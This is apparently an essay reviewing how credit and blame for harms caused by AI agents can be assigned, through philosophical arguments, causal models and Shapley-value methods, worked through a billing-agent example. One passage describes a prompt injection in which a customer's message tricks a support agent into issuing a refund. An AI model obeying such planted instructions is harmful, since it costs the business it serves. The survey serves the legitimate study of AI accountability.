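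Machines that learn while they operate upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. The manufacturer also couldn't have prevented all such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error must make some. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face harms for which it would be unjust to hold any person responsible.

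The argument shows that nothing is to blame only with the further premise that the machine can't be to blame. Matthias doesn't defend this premise and says that the gap concerns the human side of the relationship.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, on the grounds that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. But blame doesn't require complete control. We blame people for supervising an employee or a dog badly, even though nobody has complete control over either.

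The bad version of the billing story doesn't contain a responsibility gap if a reasonable engineer would have thought about rounding. The engineer couldn't have predicted which rule the agent would choose, but could have read it in the code. A gap is more plausible if everyone was careful. For example, the developer might have tested the agent thoroughly and the engineer might have tested the module well, but customers still paid too much because the rule went wrong only for a rare combination of charges that no reasonable person would have tried.

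### Whether the gap is real

One reply to Matthias is that the people who decided to build or use the machine are responsible. Matthias partly concedes this, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly warning of the dangers. The reply works well when the decision was careless. In the careful version of the billing story, we can identify who decided to use the agent but can't fault the decision.

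Perhaps a billing error that nobody was at fault for is just an accident. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who remotely steers a vehicle on Mars and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is responsible, and society absorbs the cost, as it does through taxes and insurance. If that is acceptable for the Mars vehicle, it is hard to see why the billing error should be different in kind. Matthias worries partly that such cases will become more common as people rely on learning machines. But more accidents would mainly be a reason for better compensation, and the law can make somebody pay without finding anyone at fault.

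Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the gap reduces to one of two older problems. It may be a problem of "many hands", in which so many people contributed to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. If not, we have to accept that a collective, such as a company, can be responsible. Either way, the difficulty would not be unique to AI. The many-hands description fits a bad rule that emerged from dozens of small decisions at the developer, but it fits the careful version less well, because there even a full account of everyone's contribution would reveal no fault.

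### Taking responsibility

Another reply is that someone could volunteer to take responsibility. In an earlier paper, *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022), Kiener asked whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by saying so. For example, the head of the billing team might tell customers, "I am responsible for the overcharging," despite having had no part in it.

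The strongest objection, which Kiener discusses in the later paper, is that words can't create responsibility out of nothing. This is more convincing for blame than for accountability. The announcement can give the head of the team a duty to explain the error to customers and arrange refunds, much as a promise creates a duty to keep it. But volunteering doesn't make them careless, so it can't make them deserve blame.

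### Too many responsible parties

Kiener's 2025 paper argues that AI creates too much responsibility, not too little. Kiener uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of their own, runs over a child. It would be callous for the driver to call it bad luck and walk away. Kiener thinks the driver owes the family an answer, even if it is only that the driver took care and could not have prevented the accident.

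To explain why, Kiener borrows an idea from Gardner. If a parent has a reason to take the children to the beach and fails to do it, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or apologising. The driver had an obligation to guard against hitting people and, having hit someone, should do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family. Kiener generalises this into a sufficient condition. People are morally answerable for a harm, even if they were not at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type.

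Many people meet this condition when an AI system causes harm. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer, Carol, writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, and the car's owner, Dan, fits fuel-efficient tyres with poor grip. The car crashes in fog, and it would not have crashed if either the software or the tyres had been absent. Carol and Dan are both answerable. The size of a contribution may affect how strong the duty to answer is, but not whether the duty exists.

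In both the careless and careful versions of the overcharging, the engineer, the employer and the people who built and tested the agent would all owe the customers an answer. Kiener sees a dilemma here, because it isn't practical to make all of them answer, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns of a similar danger, that responsibility for what agents do may become too diffuse to have much force. Volunteers could help with Kiener's dilemma. If the head of the team was already one of many answerable people, volunteering to answer would create no new responsibility, but it would give customers permission to single that person out.

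Critics can object that Matthias asked who deserves blame, while Kiener has shown only who owes an explanation. Kiener replies that a fair system for making people answer might remove the need for blame, except where it uncovers a fault. That is plausible for a billing error, because most customers want a refund and some assurance that it won't happen again. It is less plausible for a death, because the family may want more than a series of people explaining that they took care. The two positions are compatible, since in the version of the billing story where everyone took care, many people are accountable but nobody deserves blame.

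Kiener's condition doesn't help with credit, because nobody has an obligation to guard against a good result. When the module works, an achievement gap could remain no matter how many people contributed.

### Whether an agent could deserve the credit or blame

If AI agents could deserve praise or blame, they might deserve the credit or blame that no human does. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps on whether AI can be a moral agent. One holds that a sufficiently complex AI system could in principle have the necessary capacities, while the other holds that current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

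In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues against blaming language models. In Keshet's view, an agent is responsible for an action only if it regards the action as its own and can defend or disown it, which requires thoughts that have meaning for the agent itself. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and Keshet thinks a language model's output likewise has meaning only through people's interpretation. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, or piece of text, and a sampling procedure selects one. A second run might produce a different output, but Keshet attributes the difference to chance rather than choice. Keshet sees the same process in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and may compare several answers.

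Keshet agrees that an action can be free even if earlier events determined it, provided that the agent responds to reasons, but says language models don't because statistical correlations govern their output. A description of neurons firing wouldn't mention reasons either, yet people still act for reasons. Keshet allows that meaningful thought may have a physical basis, so describing a model's mechanism can't settle whether it responds to reasons. Keshet's account of training is also incomplete, because it covers learning to predict text but leaves out that developers also train current models by rewarding good answers the models generate.

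In *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, the blogger timfduffy argues that language models easily meet the requirement to respond to reasons, because strong arguments are more likely to persuade them than weak ones. The post compares the genes, environment and randomness that determine human actions with the weights, input and randomness that determine a model's. Frank Martela reaches a similar conclusion in a 2025 paper publicised by Aalto University. He holds that free will requires intentional agency, genuine alternatives and control over one's actions, and that agents built on language models have free will in a functional sense.

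Other philosophers have challenged particular reasons for excluding machines. In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) disputes the claim that designed agents, like manipulated people, don't really control what they do. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that a being with no feelings could still act intentionally, grasp moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why an act was wrong. Semler imagines such a being harming somebody, explaining why this was wrong and offering compensation. It is hard to say why its inability to feel the victim's pain should excuse it. But Semler thinks artificial moral agents are still a long way off, and the argument removes one objection to them without showing that any present system qualifies.

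Evidence about current models partly supports the sceptics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that the values models express can depend heavily on a prompt's wording, and that their moral responses can be inconsistent from case to case. People are inconsistent too, so these findings don't prove that models never respond to moral reasons. But they do make it risky to infer a stable moral outlook from one good answer.

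The billing firm could test its agent in the same way, by repeating the task many times and changing one detail in the instruction, such as whether a rule would take money from customers by mistake. If the agent reliably avoided unfair rules, and dropped a rule when told that it would lose customers money, there would be some case for praising its choice when the module worked and blaming it when it chose an unfair rule anyway. If an irrelevant change of wording switched it from a fair rule to an unfair one, the agent would deserve neither praise nor blame.

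## Measuring responsibility with causal models

We can find out what an agent's choice depends on by repeating its task with one detail changed. A causal model allows a similar test on an outcome that has already happened. The model is a set of variables, with equations for how each depends on the others, and we can use it to work out what would have happened if one variable had been different. Computer scientists have used such models to score responsibility and blame numerically.

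The billing module needs only three variables, each of which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't: the agent wrote a bad rounding rule, the engineer approved the code, and customers paid too much. In the original story, the overcharging required both earlier events:

overcharging = bad rule × approval

In the variant with two settings, either setting alone is enough, so the overcharging takes the larger of the two values:

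overcharging = max(engineer's setting, agent's setting)

### When an action counts as a cause

Under the but-for test, an action is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test identifies two causes in the original story but none in the variant, because changing either setting to 0 does not change the outcome.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an "actual cause" solves this problem by letting us change other things first. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give it three conditions:

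1. The action and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some contingency, or change to other variables, in which the outcome happens with the action but not without it.
3. The cause includes nothing superfluous. Dropping a match may cause a fire, but dropping a match and sneezing does not.

If the agent's setting were switched off, the overcharging would depend on the engineer's setting, so the engineer's setting is a cause. By the same reasoning, the agent's setting is also a cause.

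In this form, the second condition counts some actions as causes when they are not. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, the outcome would have depended on Billy's throw, yet Billy didn't break the bottle. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for whose rock hits, and strengthen the condition. In the imagined contingency, the action must still produce the outcome even if we reset any of the intermediate events to what actually happened. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock still doesn't hit, the bottle survives, so Billy's throw is not a cause. Similarly, if the agent's setting rounded up every charge before the engineer's setting could act, the engineer's setting would not be a cause of the overcharging.

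Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposes a simpler version that lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. On this version, the two settings are a cause only together, and each is part of that cause.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern calculate an action's degree of responsibility from the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the action. If that number is k, the degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 0 if the action is not a cause.

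Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. One voter's switch would change the winner only if five others had already switched, making the vote 6–5. So k is 5, and each voter's score is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, every winning voter is already decisive, so k is 0 and each scores 1. The five losing voters score 0.

In the original billing story, the rule and the approval each score 1, because the overcharging depended on both. In the variant, one other setting has to change before either becomes decisive, so each scores 1/2.

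The scores don't have to add up to 1. The scores for the rule and the approval total 2, and those for the six winning voters total 6. This avoids a problem with Braham and van Hees's measure, on which everyone's share fell when we added the developer's decision to release the agent. Here that decision would also score 1. But the scores are not useful for dividing a bill. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle together, and either would have shattered it, each throw scores 1/2. Chockler and Halpern point out that under American tort law the owner could still recover the whole $100 from Suzy if Billy had no money.

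They also suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and the score is useful when read that way. If the approval scores 1, nothing else in the process would have stopped the bad rule from reaching customers, so the firm may want a second check regardless of who was at fault. According to *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014), the score roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

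### Degree of blame

The degree of responsibility depends on what happened, including facts nobody knew at the time. To account for what a party believed, Chockler and Halpern define its degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility. This is the average of its degrees of responsibility in all the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each situation was.

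In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the engineer thought there was a 10% chance that the code contained a bad rule. If it did, the approval would score 1. If it didn't, there would be no overcharging and the approval would score 0. The engineer's degree of blame is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0, or 0.1.

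This seems to reward people for not considering the risks. An engineer who never considered that the rule might be wrong would score 0, while one who worried about it and approved the code anyway would score 0.1. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The degree of blame is 0 if it is based on what the doctor believed. But a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about the danger and checked the patient's blood pressure, and the degree of blame would then be high.

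The engineer's score likewise depends on which beliefs we substitute. A reasonable engineer who had taken only a brief look might put the risk at 10%, giving a score of 0.1. An engineer who had read the code closely would have known about the bad rule, giving a score of 1. To choose between these scores, we need to decide whether the engineer should have read the code closely, which we can't work out from the calculation.

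Judging responsibility before the harm can also give a different answer from judging it afterwards. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Joe sprays insecticide, which raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs the neighbour $300, so the spraying has an expected cost of $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, however, there is a one-in-three chance that they would not have caught it without the spraying, which suggests damages of $100.

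### Weighing risk against the cost of care

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what a person did with what they could have done instead. For each alternative, they calculate:

blameworthiness = (risk with the act − risk with the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

Either difference counts as 0 if it is negative. Whoever is judging chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any alternative. The larger N is, the less the cost of an alternative excuses someone for not taking it. A person's overall score is their highest score for any alternative.

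Suppose that approving the module after a brief look carries a 10% risk of overcharging. The engineer could instead have asked the agent to list its assumptions, which takes 15 minutes and cuts the risk to 4%, or tested the module thoroughly, which takes four hours and cuts it to 2%. If we measure cost in hours, the scores are:

| Alternative | Reduction in risk | Extra hours | Score if N = 10 | Score if N = 100 |
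|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a list of assumptions | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| Test thoroughly | 0.08 | 4 | 0.048 | 0.077 |

When N is 10, the engineer is most blameworthy for not asking a simple question, and when N is 100, for not testing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that this weighting is subjective. But some such weighting is necessary, because without it a man who could save a friend only by giving up his own life would be fully to blame for the friend's death.

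The formula deals better with the engineer who doesn't look, because a proper check is one of the alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also say we need not use the person's own estimate of the risk. A drunk driver may sincerely believe an accident is unlikely, but we can use the probability the driver should have assigned to it. If we do the same for the engineer, failing to think about rounding no longer lowers the score.

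The score is the same whether the module overcharges customers or works perfectly, because it measures only the decision. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat it as one part of moral responsibility, alongside causation and intention.

Causal models of responsibility measure praise differently from blame. They usually compare an act only with a default, such as doing nothing, since otherwise we could praise people for not shooting one another. They also give no praise for unintended results. An engineer who never thought about rounding could therefore be blameworthy for a bad rule but not praiseworthy for a good one, much as Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue. Groups need separate treatment because every member can have a low score for a harm the group could easily have prevented.

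### Judging an AI system by what it should have known

Qi and colleagues adapt this approach to AI systems that flag uncertain cases for a person, who then decides using both the input, such as an X-ray, and the model's output. The blameworthiness of using such a system is how much it raises the probability of error compared with having a person decide every case, discounted for any savings.

Qi and colleagues judge the AI model's responsibility for individual errors by what it should have known, so they hold both the model and the designer of its flagging mechanism responsible for every unflagged error.

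In their first case study, Qi and colleagues took eighth-grade students' essays that two people had each graded, and replaced one of the graders with GPT-4. They compared the combined grades with the official ones using a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They subtracted the result, 0.478, from 1 to get a blameworthiness of 0.522. This is not the quantity their formula defines, because the agreement measure is not a probability of error, and subtracting it from 1 assumes that human grading would have been perfect. The result also does not show how much of the disagreement was due to GPT-4 and how much to the remaining human grader.

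The other case study used a set of 5,863 chest X-rays to test a system for detecting pneumonia. A simple neural network made the diagnosis when it was confident, and a stronger network stood in for the doctor. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.896 for the stand-in alone to 0.831 for the combined system. Qi and colleagues sorted the combined system's 158 errors as follows:

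| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The stand-in would have avoided it | 73 | AI model and designer |
| The stand-in would also have made it, and the AI model didn't flag it | 83 | AI model and designer |
| The stand-in would also have made it, and the AI model flagged it | 2 | Doctor |

The errors in the middle row, more than half of the total, therefore count against the AI model and its designer because of a standard about when to ask, not because asking would have made a difference.

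No doctor took part, so the numbers don't show how responsibility would be divided in a real hospital. The stand-in for the doctor also made the comparison unusually easy, because Qi and colleagues could run it on every image. To find out what doctors would have decided, a hospital would need them to read all the X-rays meant for the AI system.

The billing agent never asked about rounding, so these rules would assign responsibility for the overcharging to the agent and to whoever designed it to ask or not ask. The engineer's approval would not affect the result, because the model does not include a person who reviews a confident decision afterwards. Qi and colleagues also leave sequences of decisions to future research, and a coding agent makes many decisions in a row.

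### Tracing failures through an agent's run

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic had already extended Chockler and Halpern's measure to sequences of decisions in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022). They point out that the original measure depends only on the fewest changes that would make an action decisive, not on how many different contingencies would do so.

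Researchers can sometimes test what would have happened if an AI agent had acted differently by running it again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) returns to one step of a recorded run, lets the agent decide again, and lets the rest of the run follow from the new decision. Repeating this many times shows how much that step affected the chance of failure. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains instructions that trick a support agent into issuing a refund. The refund command does the damage, but the agent decided on the refund one step earlier.

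Repeating an early, harmless step can also change the result, because the agent then remakes all its later decisions. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision would still make a clear difference. When a failure needs two bad steps, each can appear fully responsible, and their effects add up to about 2, just as the scores for the rule and the approval do.

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) replace a step with a corrected version and count the step as responsible if any of three proposed corrections turns the failure into a success. They repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on tasks in maths, coding, question answering and medical research. They reran the remaining steps only for coding and relied on predicted outcomes for the other tasks. A successful correction shows only that a step could have rescued the run. If better tests by the billing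 agent would have caught the rounding rule, the tests would count as responsible even though they didn't introduce it.

Both methods examine the agent's steps and leave out the people around it. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) includes human supervisors among the parties. It calculates a degree of responsibility for each message in a tamper-evident record and gives each party the highest score among its messages. An engineer whose instruction and approval both score 1 would score 1, not 2. It also reports separately whether each party had a duty, whether it breached that duty, and whether its conduct was a cause of the harm.

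Du and Chen tested this on teams of AI models solving maths problems, where several models proposed answers and another had a duty to combine them correctly. In 95–98% of the failures, the causes were a mistake by one of the solvers and a failure by the combining model. In the overcharging case, the agent corresponds to the solver and the engineer to the combining model, which should have caught the mistake. A method that identifies only one culprit would miss either the agent or the engineer.

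Language models asked to identify the culprit also blamed someone in all 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "none". Du and Chen's method blamed nobody. But Du and Chen took the correct answers from their own definition of responsibility, which is based on Chockler and Halpern's, so their results show that they can calculate the scores accurately but not that the definition is right.

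The calculation also slows as the number of possible causes grows. It could handle about eight within a one-second limit, and each additional cause doubled the work. If an agent ran four hundred commands, there would be far too many to handle unless somebody grouped them first.

### Choosing the variables and what counts as normal

Grouping events can change the scores. Chockler and Halpern represent ten of the voters in the 11–0 vote with a single variable. Changing that variable counts as one change however many of the ten switch sides, so the remaining voter's score rises from 1/6 to 1/2. They suggest correcting for this by giving variables different weights, but somebody would have to choose the weights. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) accepts that one event causes another only relative to a particular model.

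An extra variable can even remove a party from the list of causes. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. In the billing variant, we could add a variable for whether the agent's setting acted alone:

agent alone = agent's setting × (1 − engineer's setting)

overcharging = max(engineer's setting, agent alone)

These equations predict the same overcharging as before for every combination of the two settings. But both settings were on, so the agent's setting did not act alone. If we hold fixed that it did not act alone, the overcharging depends entirely on the engineer's setting, so the engineer's score rises from 1/2 to 1 and the agent's falls to 0. Halpern considers this an advantage, because such a model suits someone who wants to know only whether the lightning was a cause. The agent's developer would have an interest in asking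 only about the engineer.

We must also decide which contingencies are normal enough to consider. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. On Halpern and Pearl's original definition, the antidote is a cause of the drinker's survival, because it would have made the difference if there had been poison. Most people would disagree. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock avoid this result by considering only contingencies at least as normal as what actually happened.

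An engineer who carefully checks a module that already has a sound rounding rule is in a position like the bodyguard's. If bad rules are as normal as sound ones, and skipping the check is as normal as doing it, the check is a cause of the correct bills and scores 1/2. If agents almost never write bad rules, the check scores 0, although the engineer did the same work.

Blame depends just as heavily on what we expect of people. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, their findings about who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. The engineer's brief look is a breach only if engineers have a duty to read an agent's code more closely. The firm has to decide whether they do before it can use the score to assign blame.

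## Dividing credit and blame with the Shapley value

Degrees of responsibility don't add up to a fixed total, so a firm can't use them to divide a bonus or the cost of refunds. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, always divides the whole amount. It starts from coalition values, the results that each group of parties would have achieved without the others. A party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the result when it joins the project, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time.

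As a formula:

share of party i = sum, over every group S without i, of [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of parties, s is the number of parties in the group S, and v is the coalition value. An exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to the number shown, so 3! is 1 × 2 × 3, and 0! is defined as 1. The first bracket is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of S join before party i. With two parties, this fraction is always 1/2. The second bracket is the value that i adds by joining S.

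Shapley proved that no other method meets all of these conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole result.
- Symmetry: two parties that would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Null player: a party that would add nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: a party's share of two projects combined is its share of one plus its share of the other.

The economist Peyton Young showed in 1985 that one condition, strong monotonicity, can replace the last two. It requires that if a party adds at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, its share must be at least as large in the first situation as in the second.

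### Sharing the credit for the module

Suppose the firm scores billing modules out of 100. The engineer would score 20 alone, and the engineer and the agent together score 100. To divide the credit, we also need to know what the agent would score alone.

If the engineer joins first, the engineer adds 20 and the agent adds the other 80. If the agent joins first and would achieve 50 alone, it adds 50 and the engineer adds the other 50. If the agent would achieve 0 alone, because it never starts without an instruction, it adds nothing by joining first and the engineer adds all 100.

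| Order of joining | Engineer adds (agent alone: 50) | Agent adds (agent alone: 50) | Engineer adds (agent alone: 0) | Agent adds (agent alone: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, then agent | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Agent, then engineer | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 35 | 65 | 60 | 40 |

The engineer, the agent and the finished module are the same in both calculations. They differ only in the assumption about what the agent would do alone, which determines who gets most of the credit. In general, the engineer's share is 60 minus half of the agent's solo score.

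Either assumption can be reasonable. An agent that waits for a prompt achieves nothing by itself, but perhaps a manager could have pasted the firm's contracts into it and got a module worth 50 without the engineer. If the firm later set the agent to pick up requests automatically, the engineer's share could fall from 60 to 35 for the same work.

The engineer's solo score is also disputable, since it might be 20 after a day's work but 100 after a month's. If it is 100 and the agent never starts work on its own, the engineer would get all the credit, because the score doesn't include the time the agent saved.

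Another option is to compare the agent with a substitute. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes training teams of AI models by dividing the team's score among them. To calculate what the team would have achieved without a member, the method replaces that member with a fixed baseline, such as one that does nothing or an unchanging reference model. If the engineer could have reached 90 with a rival coding agent, and neither agent would start without the engineer, the engineer's share would be 95 and the agent's 5.

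Shares can also be negative. If the agent alone would have reached 130 on a scale with no upper limit, and the engineer's changes brought the score down to 100, the engineer's share would be −5. Yang and colleagues want this result because it penalises team members who make things worse.

### Sharing the blame, and counting the parties

For blame, we can set a coalition's value to the harm its members' conduct would cause, counting the full overcharging as 1. In the original story, the overcharging needed both the agent's rule and the engineer's approval. Whoever joins first adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each gets 1/2. In the variant with two settings, either party's setting would have been enough. Whoever joins first adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each gets 1/2 again.

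Unlike the degree of responsibility, the shares therefore don't reveal whether a more careful engineer could have prevented the harm.

Suppose we count the developer as a third party, because the overcharging also depended on its decision to release the agent. Three parties can join in six orders, and only the last to join adds anything. Each is last in two orders, so each gets 1/3. As with Braham and van Hees's measure, the engineer's share falls, from 1/2 to 1/3, though the engineer did nothing different. An engineer who wanted a smaller share could also name the cloud provider and the firm's payment processor. If the overcharging depended on ten parties, the engineer's share would be 1/10.

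A different formula wouldn't solve this problem unless it gave up efficiency or symmetry. Parties whose conduct was equally necessary are interchangeable, so symmetry requires equal shares, and efficiency requires those shares to add up to 1.

In 1977, the game theorist Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value to parties that belong to blocs. His method divides the total among the blocs and then divides each bloc's share among its members. If the agent and its developer form a bloc, the engineer's share returns to 1/2, and the agent and the developer get 1/4 each. But the developer could argue that the engineer and the agent belong together, because the engineer chose to use the agent. Under that grouping, the developer would get 1/2 and the engineer 1/4. Somebody has to decide which grouping is right before applying the method.

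### Blaming a group, then its members

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses the Shapley value to divide blameworthiness instead of causal contribution. It addresses a problem with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, which bases a person's blameworthiness on how much they could have reduced the risk of harm and what they would have had to give up to do so. Suppose a hundred fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish anyway, so they all overfish and the fish die. No fisherman could have made much difference alone, so the formula gives each one a blameworthiness close to 0, though the group is plainly to blame.

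Friedenberg and Halpern therefore first measure the blameworthiness of the group as a whole. They compare the risk given what the group did with the risk if its members had coordinated, for example by fining anyone who overfished. They then reduce the difference according to how hard it would have been to coordinate. The group would deserve little blame if the fishermen had no common language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines. The Shapley value then divides the group's blameworthiness among its members.

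In their main example, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven and fails because five members vote no. A member in the basic case believes that each of the other six has a 60% chance of voting yes. This member also believes that any group of members could raise everyone's chance of voting yes through social pressure, by five percentage points for each person who took part. Pressure has a cost, and so does switching one's own vote. The results depend on what each member believed and did:

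| Member | Group's blameworthiness | Member's share |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case: voted no, switching would have cost 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Switching would have cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds only three points per person | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| The others had only a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| Voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

When pressure is less effective, the group deserves less blame but the member deserves slightly more, because the member's own vote matters more. Even the member who voted yes gets a small share of the blame for not pressuring the others.

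Suppose the billing module had a 10% risk of overcharging customers. The engineer could have cut the risk to 4% by asking for a list of assumptions, and the developer could have cut it to 6% by building an agent that asks about unstated rules. Together they could have cut it to 2%. If we ignore costs, the group's blameworthiness is 0.08. The engineer adds 0.06 by joining first and 0.04 by joining second, so the engineer's share is the average, 0.05. The developer adds 0.04 by joining first and 0.02 by joining second, so its share is 0.03.

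Not everyone accepts that all of a group's blame must go to its members, as the efficiency axiom requires. In 1968 the philosopher David Cooper compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a specific amount that each supplies. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that he would reject the axiom.

The axiom fits compensation better, because compensation is a fixed total. A defendant who had to pay for the whole harm can try to recover some of the money from the other parties, and the Shapley value could help settle how much. Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez, whose work Friedenberg and Halpern cite, studied cases in which the damage from each party's act depends on what earlier parties did. They found that Shapley shares were reasonable and fitted some existing case law.

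### Other ways to divide blame

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare the Shapley value with four alternatives. They consider agents that make a series of decisions together, and measure how far their joint performance falls short of the best possible. The coalition value is the part of this loss that a group could have avoided if everyone else had behaved as they actually did. The methods work as follows:

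- Max-efficient rationality assigns as much total blame as possible without blaming any group for more than it could have avoided. It adapts the core, a concept from game theory.
- Marginal contribution blames each agent for the loss it could have avoided by itself.
- The Shapley value averages what an agent adds over every joining order.
- The Banzhaf index averages what an agent adds over every group, giving each group equal weight.
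- Average participation, which Triantafyllou and colleagues devised, divides each group's avoidable loss equally among the members who matter, then averages over all groups.

No method has every property they consider desirable. Validity means never assigning more blame than the total loss, and rationality means never blaming a group for more than it could have avoided. Contribution monotonicity is much the same as Young's strong monotonicity. Performance monotonicity means that an agent never gets more blame for performing better if the others' behaviour stays the same.

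The last two columns of the table apply each method to the billing module, counting the overcharging as a loss of 1. Either party alone could have avoided the whole loss in the original story, while in the variant with two settings they could have avoided it only together.

| Method | Properties | Original story | Two settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-efficient rationality | Validity, rationality, null player | 1 in total, divided in any way | 0 each |
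| Marginal contribution | Symmetry, null player, contribution and performance monotonicity | 1 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value | Validity, efficiency, symmetry, null player, contribution monotonicity | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Banzhaf index | Symmetry, null player, contribution monotonicity | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Average participation | Validity, symmetry, null player, weaker forms of efficiency and performance monotonicity | 1/2 each | 1/6 each |

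The Shapley value lacks performance monotonicity. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can have this property along with efficiency, symmetry and the null player condition. Their proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. They score 0 if both choose 0. They score 2 if one chooses 2 and the other chooses 0 or 2. Any other pair of choices scores 0.9.

If both agents choose 0, they lose 2 points compared with the best result. Either could have avoided the whole loss, so symmetry and efficiency require a blame of 1 each. If agent A chooses 1 instead and agent B still chooses 0, the score rises to 0.9 and the loss falls to 1.1. But B can no longer affect the result, because all of its choices score 0.9 when A chooses 1. B also wouldn't add anything to what A could achieve alone. B is therefore a null player, and A's blame rises from 1 to the full 1.1 even though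 A performed better.

In one of the study's simulations, one agent moved around a grid and another could override its moves for a small penalty. The overriding agent did best when it accurately predicted what the other would do. Its blame was also lowest when its predictions were accurate under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index. An engineer deciding when to override a coding agent is in a similar position, and dividing blame by Shapley value might not encourage the engineer to make those decisions well.

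The calculations also require us to know how each party usually behaves. If the firm knows only roughly how often its engineers read code closely, it has to estimate. In the simulations, using a single best estimate typically gave agents too much Shapley blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a safeguard named after William Blackstone, the jurist who preferred letting ten guilty people go to punishing one innocent person. It assigns each agent the lowest blame justified by any pattern of behaviour that fits the evidence.

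This prevents excessive blame but leaves some of the loss unassigned. Max-efficient rationality and marginal contribution assigned no blame even when the uncertainty was fairly small. Average participation stayed closest to its results with full information, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total. Assigning too little blame gives people less reason to take care.

### What each party knew and could have done

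Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, take account of what each party knew. They distinguish three kinds of responsibility for a bad outcome, each belonging to the smallest groups that meet a condition:

- Forward responsibility: before anything happened, the group could have guaranteed that the outcome would not occur.
- Strategic responsibility: at some point in the actual events, the group could have guaranteed this on the basis of what it knew.
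- Causal responsibility: the group could have prevented the outcome given what everyone else did or would have done, whether or not it knew this.

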